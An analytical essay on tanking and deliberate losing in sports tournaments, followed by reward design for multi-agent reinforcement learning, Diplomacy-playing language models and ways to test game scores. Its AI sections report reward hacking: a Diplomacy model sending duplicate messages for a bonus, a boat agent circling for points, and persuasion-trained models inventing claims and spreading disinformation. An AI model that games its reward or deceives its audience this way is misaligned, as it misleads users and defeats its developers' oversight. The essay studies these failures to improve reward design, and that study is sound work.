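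In North American basketball, the NBA's teams take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. The league has traditionally given the weakest teams the best chance of choosing first, so that they can catch up. A team that has no hope of reaching the playoffs can therefore improve its future by losing, which people call *tanking*. WTOP News' *NBA’s board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026) reports that five teams won fewer than 18 percent of their games after the All-Star break in the 2025–26 season, more than in any earlier season. Those records alone don't prove that the teams lost on purpose, because bad teams lose a lot anyway. There was more specific evidence against the Utah Jazz, which the league fined $500,000 over two games in which the team kept two of its best players out of the fourth quarter. Utah could have lost a top-eight pick if it had won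 too many games, and it went on to secure that pick.

In May 2026 the NBA's owners approved new odds for the draft lottery, starting in 2027. Of the ten teams that miss both the playoffs and the play-in tournament (a short contest for the last playoff places), the three worst get two lottery balls each and the other seven get three each. Four play-in teams get two balls each, and another two get one each. With 37 balls in total, each of the three worst teams has a 5.4 percent chance (2/37) of the first pick, and each of the next seven has an 8.1 percent chance (3/37).

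A team in the bottom three can now improve its odds of getting the first pick by winning. But a team on the edge of the play-in tournament can raise its odds from 5.4 to 8.1 percent by missing the tournament, though it gives up a small chance of reaching the playoffs. The bottom three are also guaranteed a pick no later than 12th, while other lottery teams can fall to 16th, so a team that fears a late pick more than it wants the first one could still prefer to finish in the bottom three. The league seems to expect some of this, because the reform also lets the commissioner fine teams up to $10 million, according to NBC Sports' *NBA owners overwhelmingly approve new '3-2-1' lottery reform/anti-tanking proposal* (2026).

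### What tournament rules can and cannot prevent

Dagaev and Sonin asked when a team would qualify if it lost a match but not if it won, with all other results unchanged. This cannot happen in a single *round-robin* tournament, where everyone plays everyone, as long as the ranking is *monotonic*. A ranking is monotonic if a team always ranks above another when it has at least as many wins, at least as many wins and draws combined, and strictly more on one of these counts. Ordinary football points satisfy this condition.

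A team can gain by losing a match when the same teams play in several tournaments. Suppose the winners of two round-robins qualify for a bigger event. If one team wins both, the spare place goes to the runner-up in the first. Team A has won the first tournament and B has come second. In the second tournament, A and C are competing for first place, and B plays A in the last match. If B wins, C comes first and B doesn't qualify, but if B loses, A wins both tournaments and B takes the spare place.

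Dagaev and Sonin prove that for any monotonic rankings and any rule for passing on spare qualifying places, there is some set of results in which a team qualifies only by losing. The proof assumes at least two round-robin tournaments among the same teams, with at least one place to be won in each, more than three teams, and more teams than places. It also assumes that qualifying is the only prize and that spare places pass down the final rankings.

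Dagaev and Sonin show that, with one league and one knockout cup, no team can gain by losing if spare qualifying places always go to the next team in the league. A team can still gain by losing if some go to the losing cup finalist, as they did in most European countries at the time. In Russia in 2012, with one league match left, Lokomotiv Moscow might have had to lose to Spartak to get into European competition. In Dagaev and Sonin's scenario, Dynamo wins the cup and Lokomotiv finishes sixth in the league whatever it does. If Lokomotiv wins or draws, Dynamo finishes second and qualifies for the Champions League through the league, so its cup place goes to the losing finalist, Rubin. If Lokomotiv loses, Spartak finishes second and Dynamo third, and the spare place goes to Lokomotiv. The situation never arose, because Rubin won the cup.

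Comparing teams across groups can create the same incentive. *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* (Csató, 2018) examines the European qualifiers for the 2018 World Cup, in which the eight best runners-up from nine groups reached the play-offs. The organisers ranked the runners-up without counting their matches against the bottom team in each group. Csató constructs a set of results in which Bulgaria comes second with 18 points if it beats Luxembourg. Luxembourg then finishes last, so the 6 points Bulgaria took from it don't count, and Bulgaria is eliminated with 12. If Bulgaria only draws, it still comes second, with 16 points, but Luxembourg finishes above Belarus. Bulgaria then has only the 3 points it took from Belarus deducted, and reaches the play-offs with 13.

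The example is unlikely because it requires Belarus to beat the Netherlands 7–0 and Bulgaria to beat France 8–0. But Csató's theorems identify nine real qualification systems that were open to this sort of manipulation. *When neither team wants to win* (Csató, 2018) describes an actual football match in which a draw was a weakly dominant result for both teams. A draw could never leave either team worse off than another result and might leave it better off, so neither would have needed to bribe the other.

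None of this covers the badminton players, who would have qualified anyway and wanted an easier opponent. *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?* (Pauly, 2014) proves that, under certain side conditions, no format in which the top two in each group advance can rule out deliberate losing. *Strategic manipulation in tournament games* (Vong, 2017) models players who meet in groups at each stage, prefer to get as far as possible, and don't mind exerting effort. In this model, letting only the top player in each group advance is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation. At the Olympics, this rule would have eliminated Yu and Wang if they had lost, but it would also have halved the number of pairs in the knockout rounds and made it more likely that one bad day would eliminate a strong pair.

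Vong assumes that effort doesn't reduce a player's payoff, and Dagaev and Sonin hold all the other results fixed. Without such assumptions, even a single round-robin may give players a reason to lose. Krumer, Megidish and Sela model four equally strong players who compete for two identical prizes, where effort reduces a player's payoff whether or not it leads to a win. After some first-round results, a player does better on average by losing in the second round.

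Friends who throw matches to each other are harder still to deal with. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) studies pairs in which one player loses to the other on purpose to make it more likely that one of them wins the tournament. It considers *Condorcet-consistent* rules, under which anyone who beats every opponent is certain to win. Suppose there are three players, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The organiser has to pick a winner, perhaps by lot, so at least one player has a chance of one third or more, and the other two have at most two thirds between them. If the winner of the match between those two throws it instead, the other has two wins and is certain to take the title. Any Condorcet-consistent rule therefore lets some pair raise its joint chance by at least one third.

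These results prove that opportunities exist but not that they are common. *A paradox of tournament seeding* (2020) finds that the usual ways of seeding teams by past strength can also be manipulated, but concedes that they rarely give anyone a reason to lose in advance and that its examples are hypothetical. Dagaev and Sonin answer this kind of objection by arguing that the unlikely case does too much damage when it occurs. That seems right for a World Cup, where removing the opportunity may take only a one-line change to the regulations. Rules that would make the tournament worse in every ordinary year are harder to justify. The objection that opportunities are rare doesn't apply to the draft, where several teams have a reason to lose every season.

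### Cheating or competent play

The authorities treated these cases very differently. FIFA did not punish Barbados, the badminton federation expelled eight players, and the NBA fined Utah.

The badminton players had broken a written rule. The federation charged them with "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and with conduct harmful to the sport. Beijing Review (2012) reported that the International Olympic Committee applauded the decision and called such behaviour incompatible with Olympic values. The players also deprived spectators of the contest they had paid to watch.

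In the players' defence, they were trying to win the tournament, and the format had made losing a match a sensible way to do it. Some players blamed the new group stage, and The Independent's *Badminton* (2012) reports sharp criticism of the federation for introducing it. Csató likewise traces the football cases to the qualification rules, although he acknowledges that most people think deliberate losing violates the spirit of sport.

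Both sides can be right, because losing was competent play under the format but prohibited by the rulebook. In Nguyen's terms, the players adopted the goal of winning a medal, while the organisers needed them to adopt the goal of winning each match. A best-efforts rule orders players to try to win every match, but it doesn't remove their reason for losing some.

Such a rule is also difficult to enforce because it depends on intentions. Yu said that the Chinese pair were saving energy for the knockout rounds, which athletes often do legitimately. Utah won one of the two games for which the league fined it. The badminton players were easy to catch because they served and returned so badly that the crowd jeered. A pair that hid its deliberate losing better, for example by losing 21–18 after some convincing rallies, would probably have escaped punishment.

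Barbados is easier to defend than the others because it used a published rule openly, its opponents understood the same rule and tried to exploit it, and nobody outside the match had a secret interest in the result. A Diplomacy player who gives centres to a friend is the hardest to defend, because the gift takes points from players who never had a chance to respond to the arrangement. Secret deals are part of Diplomacy, however, which makes it harder to decide which ones are unfair. A reasonable rule would let players offer anything they can deliver within the game, but not a favour in the next round.

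South Korea's 21–14, 21–11 win over the world champions is no evidence that South Korea had the better pair, because both sides were trying to lose. That would be true even if the rules had allowed it, so who was to blame makes little difference to anyone who wants to use the results.

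## Rewards for agents that learn from the score

In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts and receives numbers called rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that lead to high rewards more likely. The algorithm works only with the numbers it receives, whereas badminton officials could appeal to what the players knew about a proper match. If a developer builds the reward from a game's score, the algorithm therefore reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour nobody intended.

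### How a learner finds what players miss

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a common method to train a language model to play Diplomacy. The model plays 16 games under the same conditions, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = the game's reward − the average reward of the 16 games.

The algorithm then makes the model's behaviour in above-average games more likely. Suppose all 16 games end with the same number of centres, but in some of them the model earned an extra 0.02 for a trivial action. Only that action separates the above-average games from the rest, so the algorithm reinforces it. The effect is weak, but it can recur in the same direction over many batches.

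A human player would probably ignore the 0.02. People also have expectations about sensible play and abandon odd-looking moves before finding out how those moves score. A learning agent varies its play partly at random, over many more games than a human tester would have the patience to play. Yan and colleagues collected 6,400 games in two training runs of only 25 steps each.

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to circle in a lagoon and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race.

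The boat could exploit its score alone. When several agents learn together, they can also create scoring opportunities for one another.

### Trading one centre for ten turns

Outright wins in Diplomacy are rare and come late in the game, so a beginner gets little to learn from. *Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards to help an agent learn a distant objective. Suppose a developer gives agents +1 for each centre they capture and no penalty for losing one, perhaps to encourage bold play. Two neighbours, A and B, start with five centres each. A captures one of B's centres, B takes it back on the next turn, and they continue this exchange for ten turns.

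| Turns | Event | Reward to A | Reward to B | Change in A's centres | Change in B's centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | A captures the centre | 5 | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | B takes it back | 0 | 5 | −5 | +5 |
| Total | | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent earns 5, as much as it would for doubling its territory, while the board is the same as at the start. Losing the centre carries no penalty and lets an agent capture it again, so each agent can learn to leave it undefended without any agreement between them.

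Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the extra reward. In one notorious case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop and kept collecting a reward for progress. Their remedy is *potential-based* shaping:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the state before a move and s′ is the state after it. The potential Φ is a number the developer assigns to each state as a rough guide to how promising it is. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay.

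Let Φ be the number of centres an agent holds, and let γ = 1. F is then the change in that number, so the agent gets a reward of 1 for capturing a centre and −1 for losing one. The last two columns of the table now give the rewards, and the rewards over the loop add up to zero.

Discounting doesn't reopen the loophole, because capturing a centre and then losing it is worth exactly as much to A as doing nothing. With γ = 0.9, A receives 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 0.4 for the capture and 0.9 × 5 − 6 = −1.5 for the loss. The loss comes one step later, so the pair is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × (−1.5) = −0.95. If A keeps five centres for two turns, it receives 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 each turn, which is also worth −0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.95.

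For shaping to leave the best strategy unchanged in the undiscounted case, the extra rewards around any cycle of states must add up to zero, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). A generalisation of this condition is both necessary and sufficient. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners were not potential-based, so they changed the boat's best strategy from racing to going in circles.

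In games that end, the developer also needs to set Φ to zero once the game is over. Otherwise, with γ = 1, the shaping rewards over a whole game add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. An agent that goes from five centres to seven collects 2, so the developer has added the final control count to the objective, perhaps without meaning to. With Φ at zero after the game, the last step cancels any gains, and an agent that started with five centres receives −5 in total however it plays. Adding the same constant to every strategy's total cannot change which strategy is best, so the shaping affects only how early the agent finds out that it is doing well.

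### The same equilibria, a different outcome

Researchers used potential-based shaping with several agents before anyone had checked that the single-agent guarantee still held. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the single-agent proofs to this case, showing that the shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria. This is probably because the shaping shifts each player's total reward by a fixed amount, which doesn't change how much any player gains by switching strategy.

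But the agents may reach a different equilibrium from the one they would have reached without shaping. Suppose two neighbours can each disarm or stay armed. If both disarm, each scores 3, and if both stay armed, each scores 1. If only one disarms, it scores 0 and the armed neighbour scores 2. Both disarming and both staying armed are equilibria, since a player who stays armed alone scores 2 instead of 3, and one who disarms alone scores 0 instead of 1.

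A learner that considers its neighbour equally likely to disarm or stay armed expects 1.5 from either choice, so a small difference in its initial estimates of what each action is worth can decide which it chooses. Potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing those estimates. If Φ is higher for disarmed positions, both agents may try disarming first, score 3 each and have no reason to rearm. If Φ counts military units, they may both stay armed and score 1 each, which the theorem also allows.

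The designer can use this freedom to steer agents towards a better outcome. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, describe shaping as a way to improve both learning speed and the agents' final joint strategy. The earlier proofs assumed that each state's potential stays fixed, and this paper extends the method to potentials that change during learning.

Because potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria, it also preserves any faults in the original reward. In Welfare Diplomacy, a player who rearms in year 8 scores 2 points more than one who stays at peace, and shaping does not change that gain. The theorem rules out new loopholes like the trading loop, but the developer still has to design the underlying score correctly.

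### Individual, shared and difference rewards

When agents are supposed to work together, the developer must also decide whose reward depends on what. An *individual* reward pays each agent for its own results, and a *shared* reward gives everyone the group score. A *difference* reward gives agent i the group score G minus what the score would have been without that agent's contribution:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ.

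Suppose four programs command armies on the same side, and G is the number of centres they capture between them.

| Agent | What it does | Individual | Shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Captures three centres, two of them only with B's support | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | Supports A's attacks | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | Holds a quiet border | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | Captures one centre but keeps A from reaching two more | 1 | 4 | −1 |

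Without B, A and D would have captured one centre each, so B's difference reward is 4 − 2 = 2. Without D, A would have captured five, so D's difference reward is 4 − 5 = −1.

With individual rewards, B learns to stop helping, and D's existing behaviour is reinforced. Shared rewards train every agent towards the right goal, but they give C as much credit for holding a quiet border as A gets for attacking, which is known as the *credit assignment* problem. Over enough games, the average would show that C's choices make no difference, but each agent has to detect its own small effect among those of all the others, which gets harder as the group grows.

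Difference rewards remove much of that noise. G₋ᵢ doesn't depend on what agent i does, so if the other agents' behaviour stays the same, any action that raises Dᵢ by 1 also raises G by 1. But the developer has to estimate what would have happened without the agent, usually with a simulator or a model. The reward can also change with what "without" means. If the comparison leaves D's armies standing where they block A, the group captures three centres in that comparison rather than five, so D earns 1 instead of −1.

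In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combine difference rewards with potential-based shaping. They note that both can significantly improve what a group learns, although shaping requires knowledge of the particular problem.

Difference rewards do not correct a bad group score. If G is the total number of captures, the two traders produce G = 10 in ten turns. Neither could have traded alone, so each receives a difference reward of 10, twice what it earned from individual rewards. Difference rewards also don't help in standard Diplomacy, where the total is fixed, so there is no group score to improve.

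Conversation makes credit even harder to assign. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies Among Us, a game in which players discuss and vote on who the hidden impostor is. The training reward comes from winning and from completing tasks. A player may vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly and win because enough others voted correctly. The reward therefore contains very little information about whether a player's messages worked, and a developer may be tempted to reward messages directly.

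### What earlier Diplomacy programs learned from

The programs of 2019 and 2020 played without messages. In 2019, Philip Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet to imitate the moves in about 150,000 human games. Imitation requires no reward, although the people in those games were presumably playing for scores. The researchers then tried to improve DipNet with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but its rating did not improve.

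In 2020, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, repeated that negative result with a better network and then tried another method. Starting from networks that imitated human play, their program went through the following cycle:

1. Sample several possible sets of orders for a player, and several for the opponents.
2. Estimate how good the resulting positions are, using a *value network*, and play the orders with the highest average estimate.
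3. Train the networks to predict the orders chosen in this way and the results of the games.

This target rewards the game's single result rather than each capture, so two players cannot collect rewards repeatedly by passing a centre back and forth. However, the program depends on the value network's estimates, which are themselves a proxy for the result. Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates tends to select overestimates, as regressional Goodhart predicts. Anthony and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over several sets of opponents' orders and testing every candidate against the same sets.

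Other players also affect what a program learns. The best response to one set of opponents can be arbitrarily bad against another, so in some versions of the method the program trained against a mixture of its own earlier versions. The resulting agents convincingly beat the previous best programs but remained, in the paper's words, "fairly exploitable".

### Duplicate messages and duplicate diaries

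Yan and colleagues returned to the full game with messages. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight language model, in the harness that Duffy and colleagues had built, at a cost of about $30,000. Their reward combined several terms:

- 1.0 for each centre gained or lost, which they call a "center delta", so a loss presumably subtracts 1.0;
- 0.2 for each centre above the starting number;
- 0.02 for each message sent in a movement phase, with a penalty of 0.05 in retreat and adjustment phases;
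- a penalty of 0.1 for a malformed tool call (a badly written command to the game software).

If losses do subtract, the centre delta gives agents no net reward for trading centres back and forth. The message bonus can still be exploited, because each message adds reward that is never subtracted. Fifty messages earn as much as capturing a centre. The environment allowed up to 40 turns of actions per phase, so a model that sent just one message per turn would earn 0.80 in a single movement phase, whatever the messages contained.

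In the run where the model's play improved, it learned to send duplicate messages. Yan and colleagues found this unsurprising given the bonus, but were surprised that the model also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing.

Yan and colleagues found the first behaviour with a *sparse autoencoder*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as royal titles. The researchers passed transcripts of their trained model's games through another model, Gemma 3 27B, which already had an autoencoder with about 262,000 features, and used those features to tag the text. They did not look inside the trained model itself.

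They then looked for features that became more or less common in the agent's output during training, and used a language model to describe what each one responded to. One feature responded to duplicate messages. The researchers found the diary entries while investigating by hand, and a simple text-pattern search confirmed both behaviours. The features for the two behaviours were highly correlated.

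Yan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can spill over into similar actions that earn no reward. If so, a developer who checks only the actions the reward covers will miss some of its effects. The explanation is plausible because an update that makes repetition more likely in one kind of output could easily make it more likely in another. But the evidence comes from one successful run, and they acknowledge that they left causal relationships largely untested. Training may have made the model repetitive for some other reason. They also used no penalty for drifting from the original model, which might have limited such habits. Repeating the run without the 0.02 bonus would test the explanation directly. If the duplicate diary entries still appeared, the bonus could not be their only cause.

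The same tools helped explain why the other run stopped improving. The two runs earned similar rewards until about step 9, but one feature already differed between them at step 6. It corresponded to correctly using the command that ends a phase, which the unsuccessful model never learned to do. The reward curve eventually showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the problem.

A feature that sounds informative may still be useless to a person reading transcripts. Yan and colleagues gave 32 volunteers pairs of short extracts and asked which came from later in training, with and without a hint such as "agents increasingly issue ultimatums". Of the 18 hints, 8 improved accuracy and 10 reduced it. A hint about foreign-language use lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, partly because several extracts contained none. Each hint came with only five pairs, so the individual figures are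 rough. They are still a good reason to check a suspected hack directly, as the researchers did with their text search.

Yan and colleagues also added ten of the learned behaviours to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, which suggests that some of what the trained model learned was useful play. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. They describe ten games per condition and report a t-statistic of 2.91 (p = 0.006). If the spreads they give are standard deviations, that statistic fits 20 games per condition. Ten games would give about 2.1, which is borderline significant.

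### Competing for an audience

An agent that exploits a message bonus wastes the other players' time. When the reward is other people's approval, an agent can also raise it by misleading them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each product description, candidate biography or news article, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, chose between them. In *rejection fine-tuning*, El and Zou trained the model on the message that the majority preferred and discarded the other. A second method, *text feedback*, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of both messages. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

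El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. The table covers text feedback and gives the gain as the trained model's win rate minus 50 percent. They used GPT-4o to judge how many messages contained misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Deceptive before (%) | Deceptive after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
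| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Some of the falsehoods were small. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80, and one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media, and both increased for both models. Of the ten combinations of model and measure, only disinformation in Llama's social media posts went down.

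The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures do belong together. Qwen gained 7.5 points while its disinformation rose by 189 percent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

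Deception also did not reliably lead to success. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 percent, from roughly 9 pitches to 15, but the gain was only 0.08 points. Llama became more engaging on social media while spreading less disinformation. These two results are hard to explain if the audience preferred deception. The models may instead have learned a more vivid and specific style, which sometimes led them to invent details.

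The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. The trained models still won more often, and on average misrepresentation still rose by 18 percent and populism by 19 percent. But election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6 percent.

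GPT-4o's judgements are another source of uncertainty. El and Zou checked each of its five tests by hand on 20 examples, and most did well. Such a small check cannot rule out a false alarm rate of one or two percent, which would be as large as the reported rates of misrepresentation. A constant false alarm rate would not create an increase after training, but a change in writing style might, by triggering more false alarms.

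The gain in sales carried over to real people. Human participants preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to the result with simulated customers. Participants chose the description that would make them more likely to buy, so the comparisons didn't measure whether they would be satisfied with the product after buying it.

The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so they could not check claims against a product description. A seller could win a sale by inventing a feature and never face a complaint, much as the traders in Diplomacy gained by capturing a centre and lost nothing by giving it up. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more and punish false claims. They also warn of a "race to the bottom", but in their training the same model wrote both competing messages and made only one pass through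 the data. To test for a race, an experimenter could train two sellers separately over several rounds, let each respond to the other's latest pitches, and let some customers return the goods.

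## Testing a score before relying on it

A returned product is useful evidence about a seller because the seller's win rate doesn't count returns. Designers of game scores also need evidence that their scores don't already include, preferably before they publish a ranking or start a long training run, while the score is still easy to change. They can look for it in six steps, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

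### Write down what success would look like

Suppose a research group wants agents that can keep an agreement among seven players, and plans to score them by root Nash welfare in Welfare Diplomacy. Before running any games, the group should list the behaviour it would expect from agents with this ability, leaving out anything the score already includes. It could count how many promises the agents keep, or check whether the others rearm in time when one player starts building units. Counting centres would add little, because welfare points already include them. If the group can't think of anything to list, it has not yet decided what the score stands for.

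Researchers have to list their predictions before testing a score because they can usually find some statistic afterwards that moved in the right direction. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) took this precaution in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, which covers a contest for language-model agents. Before the contest opened, they tagged each of its five settings with the abilities they thought it required. Agents scored lower in settings tagged for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, by 10 to 20 percentage points for each tag. But only one setting, a haggling game, lacks the persuasion tag, so the persuasion result may partly reflect something else that makes haggling easier.

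### Try passive, random and one-trick players

Next, the designer should try to score well without using the ability the score is meant to measure. One test player can hold every unit in place, another can choose legal orders at random, and a third can repeat a single trick, such as taking undefended centres in the last year. Some of these checks need only arithmetic. In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, a player who does nothing as France for 25 years scores almost as much as the weakest model does on average.

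*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of more than 50 game worlds for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It uses a random player's score as a rough lower bound. In one cooking scenario, a high score depended mostly on the player's partners. The random player scored higher than any trained agent there because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners, while the trained agents interfered with theirs.

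A very low baseline can also make a poor agent look successful. Agapiou and colleagues rescale the results so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose a random player scores −100, the best agent scores 20, and an agent that never cooperates scores 0. The uncooperative agent's rescaled score is 100/120, or 0.83. Similarly, in a game called Coins, the random player did so badly that all the trained agents seemed to do well. But when the researchers watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

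A designer has reason to worry when a simple strategy scores about as well as the serious ones but produces none of the listed observations. If it does produce them, the game may be easy, or the simple strategy may be the right one.

### Build an opponent to exploit the others

The third step is to add a player whose only aim is to profit from the others. Mukobi and colleagues scripted one that switches between two existing programs. For Melting Pot, Agapiou and colleagues trained a separate exploiter directly on each test scenario for a billion steps, the same number they used for the agents under evaluation.

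In one study, researchers trained exploiters that were meant to show the highest achievable score, but in more than a dozen scenarios the exploiter did no better than a random player. Five of these scenarios came from a repeated game based on rock-paper-scissors. When the researchers trained a replacement with a different algorithm, it did very well in those five. A designer whose first exploiter fails should therefore try another method before concluding that the agents are hard to exploit.

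The designer should also test coalitions across several games. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player who gives three centres to a friend is worse off unless the friend returns the favour in a later game, so testing each game separately would miss the arrangement.

An exploiter that profits points to a weakness in the agents. If the group score barely changes while it profits, the score is also flawed, because it doesn't reflect the damage. Melting Pot's main measure has a related flaw. It averages only the rewards of the agents under test, so a group that gains at the other players' expense could score well. Agapiou and colleagues could not use the sum of all players' rewards instead, because that sum is always zero in zero-sum games. They suggest also reporting the other players' average reward and how equally those players share it.

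### Replace familiar partners with strangers

Agents that do well in self-play may have learned habits that work only with copies of themselves. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the usual way to measure this in a two-player game. Let J(a, b) be the score when a takes the first role and b the second. For two separately trained agents,

cross-play score = ½ × [J(a, b) + J(b, a)].

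The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score over all such pairs. A large gap is a reason for concern if the agents will be used with partners they have not trained with.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game that shows the problem clearly. Alice sees a cat or a dog, but Bob cannot. She can switch a light on or leave it off without penalty, remove a wall for a penalty of 5 so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. If she doesn't end the game, Bob can guess the animal or decline to guess for a reward of 0.5. Both players receive 10 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one.

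A pair that uses "light on" to mean "cat" scores 10 every time, and so does a pair that uses it to mean "dog". If Alice comes from one pair and Bob from the other, they score −10. If a fraction p of possible partners shares Alice's convention and Bob always guesses, signalling earns 20p − 10 on average. This is more than the safe 5 from removing the wall only if p is above three quarters, so Alice should remove the wall when her partner is a stranger.

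Most of the language models didn't find the safe strategy. Gemini 3 Pro did well when paired with itself because it always used the light to mean a cat. When it played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob, GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog, and each model's reasoning treated its own convention as the normal one. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually found the safe strategy. Results for newer models are mixed. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

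Even a self-play result can depend on small details and on the number of players. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 percent of trials, but in only about 5 percent when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy. In the rest of those trials, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same model often coordinated better than the Nash benchmark in two-player games, but much less reliably in teams.

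Scores don't always collapse in cross-play. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent, which averaged 14.9 points in self-play, into teams of o4-mini agents, which averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between those two averages. This is preliminary evidence from one pair of models, but it suggests that the gap between self-play and cross-play scores depends on how much a game relies on arbitrary conventions.

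A group that has only its own agents can train several from different random starting points, or *seeds*, and pair those. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this is a fair substitute for pairing with agents that other people have built. They trained 176 agents using 22 versions of the same method, discarded the 11 versions that did badly in self-play, and compared pairs from the same version with pairs from different versions. The averages were almost identical (4.89 and 4.85). This result is reassuring, but it covers only one training method in one game, and all the versions came from the same group.

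Wolski and colleagues also advise using enough seeds. In one version, three of the eight seeds produced weak agents. If every agent plays every other, 18 of the 28 pairings include at least one weak agent. Treating the 28 results as independent would make the average look more certain than it is, so the researchers use each seed in only one pairing per version when they estimate the margin of error.

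### Held-out populations

Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners on a larger scale. Researchers may train their agents in a game world for as long as they like, but the agents meet these partners only during the evaluation. The agents under test are the majority in *resident* scenarios and the minority in *visitor* scenarios. In one world, 16 players plant and eat berries, which ripen faster when most of the field is a single colour. Each player gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of their favourite colour and 1 for any other. In one visitor scenario, four agents that prefer red join twelve bots that plant green, and have to accept a green field.

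The Concordia Contest, which Smith and colleagues ran in 2024, applied this approach to language models. Twenty-five teams wrote programs around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and practised on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the programs on 14 scenarios the teams had not seen, and the best entrants also played one another. The average score was 0.426 out of 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" baseline. Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than in the evaluation, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to those scenarios. The low average doesn't show how well current models would do, but a drop like this should worry a designer using any model.

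Held-out partners stay useful only while developers cannot train against them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the suite, proposed updating the test populations with newer agents as training methods improve. A designer could also keep some partners unpublished.

### Raise the pressure in steps

The fifth step is to optimise the score at increasing levels of optimisation pressure and plot it beside the independent observations at each level. The designer could measure this pressure by the number of training steps, or by the number of candidate programs they pick the best from.

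Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a simple way to measure what goes wrong. Let λ be the pressure, from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the best possible play on the proxy. Let f(λ) be the true reward that the resulting agent earns, scaled so that the worst possible behaviour gets 0 and the best gets 1. If f peaks at λ*, then

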